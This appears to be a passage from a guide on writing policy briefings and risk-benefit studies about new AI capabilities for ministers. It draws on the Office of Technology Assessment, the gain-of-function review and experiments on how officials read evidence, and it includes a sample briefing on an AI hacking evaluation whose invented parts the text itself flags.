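None of the three bodies tells governments what to do. POST includes a range of views without adopting any. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) notes. The UN panel offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

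These bodies have good reason not to recommend policies, because their readers disagree about policy. POST works for committees with members from opposing parties. The UN panel has American, Chinese and Russian members and writes for governments that want very different rules. If it recommended a licensing system, governments that opposed licensing could dismiss the evidence along with the advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* gives the panel's aim as "to inform rather than dictate policy choices".

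The drawback is that readers may infer a recommendation the briefing doesn't make. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, reported the September brief as a call for action. The headline had some basis, since the press release quoted panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The July launch separated evidence from advice more clearly. The experts presented the evidence, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

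An evaluation body that advises one government has less need to be this strict. Its staff should still list options without choosing one, but members of the advisory council can add a signed recommendation if the minister wants one.

### A one-page briefing on a new capability

The most useful order puts the decision before the evidence, so that a minister who stops reading halfway still knows what she has to do:

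1. A title that states the finding.
2. The decision and its deadline, with the reason for the deadline. If she doesn't need to decide yet, the page tells her when to look again.
3. What changed, with the number of attempts and a comparison with earlier models.
4. How sure the staff are, what they did not test, and where the experts disagree.
5. At least three options, including doing nothing new, each with its main drawback.
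6. What evidence would change the assessment, and the date of the next update.

Writers are tempted to be vague about the fourth item. A House of Lords Library briefing on losing control of AI states directly that nobody knows how quickly the relevant abilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. It explains that this is why experts disagree about when, if ever, the risk will become significant.

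UK AISI staff could have sent the page below to a minister in December 2026. The test results and the figure for open models are real, while the deadline, the options and the planned test are invented.

> **An AI model can now take over a simulated network with strong security controls**
>
> *8 December 2026. Review by 15 January.*
>
> **Decision.** We need a decision by 18 December on whether to warn hospitals, because they will cut their staffing for the holidays after that date.
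>
> **What changed.** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over our hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.
>
> **How sure we are.** We are almost certain that the model could do this again on the same network. We don't know whether it could beat a security team, because the network had none. We had switched off the model's safeguards, so an ordinary user would find it harder to get this help. We did not test how much it helps a person with little hacking skill.
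>
> **Options.**
>
> 1. Warn hospitals now. Some may pay for extra night staff they don't need.
> 2. Wait for our test against a live security team in February. Hospitals would have no warning over the holidays.
> 3. Ask OpenAI to let only approved defenders use the model for hacking tasks. Other security teams would lose a useful tool. The restriction may not help for long, because free models have recently caught up within four to seven months.
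>
> **What would change our view.** If a live team stopped most attacks, we would worry less about organisations with staff on duty at night, but no less about the others.

The page leaves out the 95% interval for the success rate. The minister would face the same decision even at the lower end, 74%, so the interval can go in an annex. The page has to mention the missing security team because it affects the choice between the first two options.

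The staff also give no probability that criminals will attack a hospital over the holidays, because the test measured only what the model can do.

### How briefings go wrong

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The writer treats a single test as a forecast | "Will" or "soon" follows one result, with no condition attached | Name the test, state the assumption and give the range of dates it implies |
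| The summary loses the uncertainty | The full text has "may" or "if" and the summary does not | Ask the person who wrote the finding to check every verb in the summary |
| The page mentions only one option | The minister can only say yes or no | Add doing nothing new and one other realistic choice, with the drawbacks of each |
| A spoken briefing leaves no record | People who attended give different accounts of it | Send everyone a short note the same day and ask for corrections |

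News reports about the UN panel show how the first of these faults happens. In July the panel cited one study, which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel wrote that if this trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported that agents "will soon complete" such tasks, without mentioning the study or the condition that the trend continue.

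A writer can avoid this by working out what the trend implies. Suppose today's agents can complete a task that takes a programmer eight hours, and the minister wants to know when they will manage a 40-hour task. The number of doublings required is

$$\log_2\frac{40}{8}\approx 2.3$$

That takes about 9 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 16 if it is seven. The writer can then tell her that in 9 to 16 months, agents will be able to do a week's work if the trend lasts, which is more useful than "soon" and easier to check later.

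Changing a verb can remove uncertainty from a statement. The panel said in its September press release that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". The Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a claim that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a matter of corporate governance.

Leaving out uncertainty is more misleading when a claim has several steps. Staff might see an 80% chance that a model could beat a typical hospital's defences, a 70% chance that criminals will get hold of it this year if it could, and a 60% chance that they will use it on a hospital if they do. Each step is probable, but the chance of all three is only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. If a summary drops each "probably", the minister will expect an attack that the staff think is unlikely. She may still want to act, but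 she should know that the chance is about 34%.

Options can be lost in the same way. *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reduced the panel's September brief to a demand that governments act at once. It left out that the panel had reviewed several approaches and recommended none. An official who shortens a page of options for a busy minister can likewise keep only the one he prefers, so the staff should ask to see the version the minister receives.

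A briefing needs a written note even if it is recorded. On 19 June 2026 the General Assembly was briefed on the panel, and the United Nations (2026) put an automatic transcript of the meeting online with a warning that it may contain errors and is not an official record. The transcript begins almost 23 minutes before the Assembly's president opens the meeting, with an unidentified speaker apparently repeating "I'm sorry" and "It's okay". The software had probably misheard background noise. A minister who has to defend a decision in Parliament needs a more reliable record. A few lines are enough to cover what the staff told her, what she asked, what she decided, and what they promised to find out. A secret discussion still needs a note, though the note can be secret too.

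## Writing a study of pros and cons

A minister may learn from a briefing that a model has become good at hacking, and see three possible responses with a drawback for each. She may still not know how large the drawbacks are or which response would do the least harm overall. To find out, the staff have to assess every response against the same list of effects. That takes longer than writing a briefing, and they need help from people who know about hospitals, insurance and software sales as well as AI.

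### From the decision to the outside review

The staff begin by writing down the decision, who will make it and by when. For the flaw-finding model, they might write: "Should the government ask the company to limit the model to approved defenders for its first three months? The minister has to answer by 1 March." A study called "The risks and benefits of AI hacking tools" could take a year and still not help her decide.

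The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, found some support for starting with a problem. For an internal review, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five staff members graded 18 of the office's reports. They gave better marks for policy analysis to the 13 reports about how to fix a problem than to the five about the consequences of a technology. Five reports are too few to prove much, and the reviewers suggested that the difference may arise because current problems are easier to analyse than future ones.

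Next the staff set the baseline, which is what will probably happen if the government does nothing. In this case, the company releases the model to everyone next month. The baseline differs from today's situation because attackers will get better free tools over the next few months anyway. If the staff compared the release with today's level of attacks, they would blame the new model for some attacks that would have happened without it.

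The options should include doing nothing, and the minister should be able to carry out each of them. A British minister cannot order a permanent ban on the model under current law, so the study should include a ban only as a bill that Parliament would have to pass. Writers sometimes put their favourite option between two absurd ones, which would be harder if a supporter of each option wrote its description.

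The staff then list the effects and who bears them:

| Effect | Who bears it | Release now | Defenders first for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Organisations that run the software | Anyone can look for flaws at once | Approved teams start first, and small organisations may have to wait |
| Attacks | Hospitals, their patients and other targets | Criminals get the model on the first day | Criminals have to wait, unless they steal it |
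| Sales | The company and its customers | No loss | Three months of lost sales and use |
| Future testing | The government | No change | The company may be less willing to share its next model |

For each effect, the staff give a range and say whether they measured it, took it from a similar case or asked experts. They might use sales records to estimate that a three-month delay would cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, while estimates of the damage from attacks could differ by a factor of ten. Some effects, such as patients' fear of going to a hospital after an attack, are very hard to price. The table should still describe them in words, because leaving them out would count them as zero.

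The staff now change one estimate at a time to see whether a different option comes out best. Most changes won't affect the ranking. The few that do affect it show the minister which estimates her choice depends on, and show the staff where to spend their remaining time.

People who had no part in the study should check it before the minister sees it. These reviewers should include at least one supporter of each option, and they need the calculations as well as the text.

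### A worked example with a break-even point

The figures in this example are invented and simpler than those a real study would use. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives attackers serious uplift. If it does, attacks after an immediate release will cause $20 billion of damage. If it doesn't, there will be no extra damage. The expected cost of releasing the model now is therefore 20*p* billion dollars.

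Giving defenders three months of exclusive access costs $2 billion whatever happens, because the company loses sales and other customers have to wait. In return, defenders fix many flaws before criminals can look for them, so serious uplift would cause only $5 billion of damage. The expected cost is 2 + 5*p*. The two options cost the same when

$$20p = 2 + 5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{2}{15} \approx 13\%$$

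Below 13%, the release to everyone is cheaper. Above it, the release to defenders is.

| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Defenders first | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cheaper option | Release now, by $0.5 billion | Defenders first, by $1.0 billion |

Two experts who agree about every cost can still want different policies if one puts *p* at 10% and the other at 20%. They can discuss why their estimates differ instead of arguing about whether the model is "dangerous". A further test is worth waiting for only if its result could move *p* across the break-even point.

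The break-even point also depends on the costs. In general it equals the fixed cost of waiting divided by the damage that waiting prevents:

| Change to the original figures | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 2/15, or 13% |
| Waiting costs $1 billion | 1/15, or 7% |
| Waiting costs $3 billion | 3/15, or 20% |
| Damage after the head start is $12 billion, because criminals soon get a similar free model | 2/8, or 25% |

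If *p* is 10%, the minister's choice depends on whether waiting costs $1 billion or $2 billion. In that case, the staff should check the sales figures before they spend another month refining the damage estimate.

Experts will often give very different values for *p*. Suppose nine members of the advisory council say 8% and three say 30%. The average is 13.5%, slightly above the break-even point, so the calculation narrowly favours defenders. But nine of the 12 estimates are below that point, so a minister who saw only which option each estimate supported would see a majority for immediate release. The average is not necessarily right either, so she also needs to see the spread of estimates.

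### What the sum leaves out

The $20 billion doesn't include extreme harms. Suppose serious uplift also brings a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1,000 billion, such as a long failure of the electricity grid. That adds 0.01 × 1,000, or $10 billion, to the expected damage, and releasing the model now costs 30*p*. Whether the disaster changes the choice depends on how much of the added risk the head start prevents:

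| Share of the added risk that the head start prevents | Cost of defenders first | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 15*p* | 13% |
| Half | 2 + 10*p* | 10% |
| All | 2 + 5*p* | 8% |

If the head start prevents none of the added risk, the disaster makes both options worse by the same amount and the break-even point does not change. People who cite a possible disaster as a reason for delay therefore need to explain how the delay would make it less likely. If they can, even a very unlikely disaster can determine which option is better.

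A minister may also reject the average as a guide and use maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin is one of several decision rules in a working group's draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's advice on research that makes viruses more dangerous. In the release example, the worst outcome is a $20 billion loss after immediate release and a $7 billion loss if defenders go first. Maximin therefore favours letting defenders go first, even if *p* is only 1%.

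The opposite rule, maximax, compares options only by their best outcomes. The best outcome is no loss with immediate release and a $2 billion loss with defenders first, so maximax favours immediate release even if *p* is 90%. NSABB thought maximax would rarely suit science policy, because most people want some protection against harm. It also warned that strict maximin could block almost any new technology. Weighing outcomes by their probability avoids both extremes, but it requires probabilities that the evidence may not support.

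The sum counts a dollar lost by the company the same as a dollar lost by a hospital. Much of the cost of waiting falls on people who would profit from the model, while patients who have never heard of it bear part of the damage from attacks. If the minister counts each dollar lost to attacks twice, she compares 40*p* with 2 + 10*p*. The break-even point falls to 2/30, or about 7%, and at *p* = 10% she would now choose defenders first. The minister has to choose this weight herself, though the staff can work out its effect. She also has to decide whether losses at foreign hospitals count.

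Finally, the sum doesn't include what she can do later. After three months, she can ask the company to extend the limit if defenders need more time. After a general release, she can ask the company to restrict access again, but by then criminals may have found flaws they can use without the model.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment wrote its studies

The office usually gave a report to a team of two to six people, most often a mix of natural and social scientists. The team worked with an advisory panel of outsiders from different sides of the issue. The team also held workshops, hired contractors and sent its drafts through several rounds of outside review. The main parts of the finished report were an analysis of the problem and a set of options for Congress.

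A full report typically took 18 to 24 months. Four people working full time for 18 months, for example, would use 72 months of staff time. Some good reports needed far less staff time. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* about 15. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject.

As the 1993 reviewers noted, a report that came too late for one bill could still be useful to a later Congress, and several laws drew heavily on reports published about five years earlier. A late report on a frontier model is less likely to be useful, because better models may replace that model within months. The body could study subjects that change more slowly in advance, such as how quickly hospitals install security fixes and what an attack costs them. When a new model arrived, staff would then only need to estimate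 what it changes.

### What the 1993 review found wrong

The office's reviewers combined their own grades with the views of people who used the reports. Four former congressional staff evaluated 12 reports, current staff gave interviews, and ten outside experts attended a workshop. Nearly all of them thought the office was the best, or close to the best, at analysing technology policy. The reviewers graded 18 reports, two chosen by each of the office's nine programme managers, so the faults they found may have been more common in its other reports.

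| Subject | What the reviewers found in the 18 reports |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the options | About eight had little or none |
| Objectivity | Seven had lapses that the reviewers considered a problem, most of them minor |
| Ease of reading | Eight were no better than "okay" |
| Positions of the groups involved | Six did a poor or only fair job of analysing them |
| Recommendations | Seven made some, openly or by implication |

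The weak analysis of options was the most serious fault, because it left out the comparison Congress needed. Those eight or so reports listed things Congress could do but included little on whether they would work, what they would cost or how they compared. Project directors most often said they had developed their options through staff brainstorming or by sitting and thinking. Nearly all of them had spent more time on the problem than on the solutions. Congressional staff told the reviewers that the Office of Technology Assessment might as well leave options out if it wasn't going to analyse them.

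An AI evaluation body could easily make the same mistake. Its staff are experts on what models can do, so they may spend ten weeks on test results and write the options on the final day. The head of the study could prevent this by reserving half the time for the options and assigning them to someone who didn't run the tests.

Some of the lapses in objectivity came from omissions. One report discussed how to carry out a policy without explaining why the policy was a good idea. Only a few reports included options that would reduce the federal government's role, and an outside expert complained that the office usually favoured more intervention. An evaluation body faces a similar risk if every option in its studies gives the government a new task.

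The reviewers suggested several remedies, including an editor to make reports easier to read and a panel of senior staff to examine reports whose objectivity had been questioned. They also proposed lending staff between programmes, because people in different parts of the office rarely learned from each other's methods. Most of the current congressional staff they interviewed had time to read only the summary, while others used it to find the chapter they needed. A study for a minister should therefore let her trace every claim in the summary to the page that supports it.

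### The Government Accountability Office's handbook

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and also carries out technology assessments. It set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) is for its own staff and anyone else who wants to use it. ExecutiveGov summarised the handbook's three stages as deciding the scope, developing an initial design and carrying it out. Staff may have to return to an earlier stage as they learn more.

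The handbook treats policy options as part of the design and covers them in a separate appendix. This could help prevent the thin analysis of options that was the main weakness of the 1993 sample. GAO develops its options in light of Congress's policy goals, either actual ones or ones its analysts suppose Congress might have.

Staff can advise the minister without knowing or choosing her goal if they name the goal each recommendation serves. If she wants the lowest average cost, the flaw-finding model should go to defenders first when *p* is above 13%. If she wants to avoid any chance of a loss above $10 billion, it should go to defenders first whatever *p* is, because the largest possible loss is then $7 billion.

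This approach still depends on finding a goal precise enough to use. GAO lists determining the policy objective and measuring potential effects among the challenges its analysts face. A goal like "keep AI safe" would not help them choose between the two releases. Legislators may also prefer a vague goal, because members who want different things can all vote for it.

### The gain-of-function review

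The closest precedent for a study of a dangerous AI capability is an American review, begun in 2014, of gain-of-function research on viruses. Such research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is harmless, and some helps make vaccines. But two research groups had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. Critics feared that such a virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could use the published method to make a weapon.

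In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals. None of the failures had involved gain-of-function work. The government asked NSABB for advice, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, hired the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

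NSABB first advised on how to design the assessment, and its members unanimously approved the *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* in May 2015. NIH paid the ethicist Michael Selgelid for a separate analysis of the values at stake, and the National Academies of Sciences held two public meetings. So one group gathered the evidence, another advised on what to do about it, and the government kept the power to decide.

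#### What the contractor could and could not measure

Gryphon's study took eight months and had three parts, on laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse, and benefits. Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study compared altered viruses with natural ones to find the change in risk.

The comparison helped separate worrying experiments from ordinary ones. Making a coronavirus spread more easily between people could greatly increase the danger, while helping a weakened vaccine strain grow in the laboratory carried little risk and had benefits no other method could provide. The most likely threat of deliberate misuse came from someone who already worked in a laboratory, or from an outsider with that person's help.

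But NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, the actual chance of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that their company could not provide it. Human error caused most of the risk, but they found almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, so they used error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The United States also had no complete national record of laboratory accidents.

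Without an absolute figure, readers could not tell whether an increase in risk mattered. A government might accept a tenfold increase that takes the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in 100 million, but a doubling from 1% to 2% would be far more worrying. NSABB also pointed out that the choice of natural virus affected the result. For pandemic flu, Gryphon had used the 1918 virus, which is so dangerous that hardly any change could make it look much worse.

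AI staff make a similar choice of baseline whenever they measure uplift, because a new model may add little compared with the best free model but a lot compared with a search engine. As with the viruses, a small uplift over a very capable free model does not mean the total risk is small.

#### An outside reviewer's calculation

Gryphon's draft came out in December 2015 and ran to about a thousand pages. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015), a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained that reviewers had less than a month to comment before the board's January meeting. He therefore examined only the chapter on accidents, and found that it didn't give sources for its data.

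He also objected to the way Gryphon expressed some of its results. It had estimated that accidents in 100 influenza laboratories could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Such a long interval can sound safe to a reader who forgets how many people a pandemic might kill. Klotz used Gryphon's figures to calculate the expected number of deaths from a year of work with an altered bird flu virus in one laboratory:

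1. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, so it supposed that three had gone unnoticed. That is 3 in 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.15% a year.
2. A laboratory with stricter precautions, like those for SARS, would have about 3% of that risk, or 0.0045% a year.
3. Gryphon put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at about 0.4%.
4. Klotz assumed that a pandemic would infect a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people and kill 5% of them, or about 91 million.

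$$0.000045 \times 0.004 \times 91{,}000{,}000 \approx 16$$

On these figures, one laboratory would start a pandemic about once in 5.6 million years, yet the average toll would be 16 deaths a year. Klotz thought the figure for step three could be 50 times too low, which would raise the toll to about 820. He wanted the government to ban the creation and study of live bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals.

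Klotz's calculation shows what an outside reviewer can add, because it turns a reassuring number into one that a minister would want to discuss. But it depends heavily on guesses. If the virus killed 0.1% of the people it infected instead of 5%, the toll would fall to about one death every three years. The first step relies on three infections that nobody had observed. Klotz also left out any lives the research might save, so his result alone cannot show that a ban is better.

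Gryphon's study could not fill that gap. NSABB noted that the study did not estimate how likely a particular benefit was or how large it would be. It also examined the risks of alternative research methods less thoroughly than their benefits. Because the study put risks and benefits on different scales, readers could not subtract one from the other as in the release example.

#### What the board advised

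NSABB praised the assessment as thorough and generally well done, and used it mainly to narrow down which gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It decided that only a small share did: work likely to produce a virus that both spreads widely and causes severe disease. It advised the government to have a panel from several fields review such proposals before funding them, and to fund only those that met eight principles. One principle was that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well.

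The board considered listing experiments that nobody should do, but preferred principles that could apply to new kinds of research. It approved the report unanimously on 24 May 2016, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). At the same meeting, Casagrande said the draft did not fully match his company's findings about viruses that evade immunity. His colleague Corey Meyer warned that the board's definition might cover harmless changes, such as adding a fluorescent marker to the SARS virus. The board replied that it meant only viruses whose pandemic potential had increased.

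Speakers at the meeting also described drawbacks of the pause itself. Gryphon's Ryan Ritterson reported that many researchers had stopped work because they weren't sure whether the pause covered them. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, feared that the pause was discouraging young scientists from entering the field. A study of delaying an AI model should look for similar effects, such as defenders who stop using tools that the restriction doesn't cover.

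#### The resulting policy

The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own framework in December. HHS required a panel from several fields to review risky proposals before an agency decided whether to fund them, much as the board had advised. NIH then lifted the pause, more than three years after it began (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, NIH, 2017). The panel reviewed two of the paused projects in 2018 and found both acceptable with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

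The study and the board's advice probably influenced this policy, but HHS had already adopted a narrower framework for bird flu research in 2013 and might have extended it without a thousand-page assessment. The government also did not follow all of the advice. The board wanted it to consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents and near misses, which would have helped the next assessor estimate the absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that the White House guidance didn't address this gap.

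The policy did not settle the dispute. A broader set of rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials took more than 14 months to issue the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. For borderline projects, researchers and their institutions must write a full risk-benefit assessment, and an independent body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

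So officials have banned a category, as Klotz wanted for one kind of virus, and kept individual reviews for borderline cases. They still have to judge which research belongs in the category, since the definition covers only work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A government that banned the release of "dangerous" AI models would also have to assess borderline models, and without data on actual harm, its assessors would have to guess, as Gryphon did.

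### Whether a study should recommend an option

After months of work on a study, analysts probably understand the options better than anyone else in government. If they believe one is clearly best, keeping quiet wastes what they have learned. A busy minister may also find a list of options without a recommendation unhelpful, or ask an adviser who has read only the summary to choose for her. A stated recommendation can be easier to challenge than a preference hidden in how the analysts describe the options.

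One argument against making recommendations is that they can weaken trust in a study. Congressional staff told the 1993 reviewers that the Office of Technology Assessment's reputation for objectivity was essential to its work, and most thought it took a risk whenever it recommended something. Readers who dislike a recommendation may also dismiss the evidence. Authors who know they must choose an option may start to favour evidence for it. A recommendation also depends on value judgements, such as how much a patient's loss should count against a company's, and a minister has more right than a study's authors to make them.

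The office's own practice was less strict than many of its staff believed. Some thought the law forbade recommendations, but it didn't, and the reviewers found no written rule against them from the board or the director. Of the other agencies that served Congress, the Congressional Research Service almost completely prohibited recommendations, while the Government Accountability Office made them routinely. Serving members of opposing parties therefore does not by itself rule out making recommendations.

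Avoiding recommendations didn't guarantee objectivity either. The reviewers traced only a few of the problems they found to recommendations. Others came from one-sided evidence, unstated assumptions and missing options, which can mislead readers just as badly when a study recommends nothing.

The reviewers distinguished between two kinds of recommendation. Some rested on the report's data and analysis and depended little on the reader's values. Others seemed to reflect the preferences of the office's own staff, who hadn't given their reasons. Three of the 18 reports contained well-supported recommendations of the first kind. Many congressional staff accepted that, when the evidence was overwhelming, the office might even have a duty to name the best way to reach a stated goal.

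The assessment staff of an AI evaluation body can follow the same rule. They could write: "If you want the lowest average cost and accept our estimate that *p* is about 20%, give the model to defenders first. If you think *p* is below 13%, release it now." The minister can see which beliefs lead to each choice without having to adopt the staff's values. Any recommendation from the advisory council can stay separate from the study, as NSABB's did from Gryphon's assessment, so that a reader who disagrees with the council can still use it.

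## Choosing between a briefing and a study

A small evaluation body may have time for a one-week briefing or a six-week study before a minister decides, but not both. Experiments on how officials use evidence can help it choose by showing which kinds of information change officials' minds and which kinds they misread. The choice also depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or a delay would be, which the staff can estimate for a particular model.

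### Briefings for legislators and mayors

The clearest evidence that a briefing can change a politician's position comes from an experiment in an American state legislature. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) had a staffer brief 76 members of the lower house, one at a time, on bills about military veterans. The staffer worked for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, which had not endorsed any of the bills, and brought a short report on what each bill would change and cost. Zelizer picked four of the 16 bills at random for each legislator's briefing, so he could compare those four with the 12 that the legislator was not briefed on.

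Legislators cosponsored a bill 8.1% of the time without a briefing and 13.5% of the time with one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points, so the briefings probably increased cosponsorship, but the effect may have been small.

More support for bills doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. One bill had a serious drafting error when the briefings took place. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but legislators who had heard about it were still 17 points less likely to vote for the bill. Some of them may have been reacting to a problem that no longer existed. A minister who remembered a briefing about an earlier version of a model could do the same. Zelizer singled out this bill only afterwards, and one bill is weak evidence of whether briefings improve decisions.

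The briefings mostly influenced legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), the published article on the experiment, therefore warns that information can polarise a legislature. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four later experiments in two states, in which a nonpartisan staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate advocate did. That is a reason for the assessment staff, rather than the company that made the model, to brief the minister.

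Brazilian mayors also responded to a spoken briefing. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. A presenter described research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, and the mayors left with a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters.

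About 32% of the municipalities in the control group did. Attending the session raised the share by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so inviting them raised the share by roughly four points on average. An evaluation body that offers briefings to busy officials should expect an effect closer to the smaller figure.

Reminder letters are cheap, and few people object to them. Asking a company to delay a profitable model is much harder, so the same amount of evidence might have less effect. Hjort and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked just as well.

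### Written briefs and emails

Written briefs have a weaker record. *What difference does a policy brief make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) tested several versions of a brief on farming research against a control group, asking readers for their opinions before and after. The journal version, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), reports that the brief helped some readers form an opinion, but finds no evidence that it changed beliefs readers already held.

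The researchers emailed 75,000 people, and about 1% responded (World Economic Forum, 2015). Research to Action (2012) describes the participants, just over 800 of them, as self-selected, highly educated and interested in the topic. If the result from this unusual group also holds for ministers, a written brief will be most useful when a capability is so new that the minister has no view of it yet.

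Only one of these experiments was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails gave expert information, some told a story about AI's effects, and the rest only described the think tank. Offices engaged 28% more with expert information and 34% more with stories than with the description of the think tank. In a later article, Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

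Engagement with an email shows legislators' interest, but not their later decisions. The emails were also sent before ChatGPT existed, and legislators have heard far more about AI since. Staff could still open a briefing with one concrete case, such as an attack on a hospital, as long as they say how likely it is.

### Side-by-side comparisons

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested a page layout in the experiment most relevant to a study of pros and cons. It recruited 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies, 13% of those invited. The officials read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes, including how many people each reached, what it achieved and how long the effects lasted. They then chose the highest cost at which they would fund each.

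If an official cared only about impact, a programme with ten times the impact would be worth ten times as much to her. Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, which means that a tenfold increase in impact only about doubled the amount officials would pay:

$$10^{0.33}\approx 2.1$$

When officials saw two versions of a programme on the same page, the elasticity rose by 0.26, and a tenfold increase in impact roughly quadrupled the amount. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the elasticity by nearly as much, 0.20, even though it added no new facts.

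Some officials may have had good reasons to value a programme for more than its impact, but those reasons probably aren't the whole explanation, because a new layout made a difference. Toma and Bell found the same problem among 500 members of the American public, who were even less sensitive to impact at first. Combining the two aids roughly doubled the improvement.

It is less clear whether experience solves the problem. The 2022 paper found that officials with more experience of such decisions were more sensitive to impact. But the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a summary of the research, reports no correlation between sensitivity and self-reported experience of evaluation.

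A study of pros and cons normally includes a table like the one in this experiment. Briefings often leave it out, though it takes up only half a page. If the staff already have rough figures for each option, they can give the minister much of this benefit by adding the table to a briefing.

The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a newer experiment that also uses side-by-side tables. Participants compared hypothetical evaluations of programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and said which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the evidence, such as whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. This design can show which facts persuade people, but not whether a table works better than a page of text, because everyone saw tables.

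### How officials read uncertainty

Officials can also misjudge how much to trust a result. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran an experiment at development bank workshops. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 took part, and the study added other participants later. Officials, aid staff and researchers first rated how likely a programme was to have various effects. They then saw results with randomly varied estimates and confidence intervals, and answered again.

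Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could make someone expect an effect almost 10% larger than correct reasoning would imply, and give a 95% range that is 31% too narrow. The biases did not differ significantly between officials and researchers, so an advisory council may need as much help interpreting evidence as the minister does.

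The evidence for excessive optimism is mixed. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found no general tendency to favour good news. The officials also wanted research enough to give up lottery tickets worth about $36, on average, to see a study's result. But they gave too little weight to sample size. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another, which would justify 11 times the relative weight under standard statistical assumptions, but the officials gave it less than twice as much.

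People responded better to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. For a minister, "3 of 10 attempts" is therefore probably more useful than "7% to 65%".

### No experiment compares the two formats

None of these experiments gave some officials a briefing and others a pros-and-cons study of the same decision:

| Participants | What the researchers tested | What they compared it with |
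|---|---|---|
| State legislators | A personal briefing on a bill | No briefing on that bill |
| Brazilian mayors | An invitation to a session that ended with a printed brief | No invitation |
| Readers interested in development | One version of a written brief | Another version, or the control group's material |
| State legislative offices | An email with expert information or a story about AI | An email about the think tank |
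| US federal officials | Two versions of a programme together, or a cost calculator | The same officials' answers when they saw one programme at a time, without the calculator |
| Development workshop attendees | One set of estimates and intervals | A different set |

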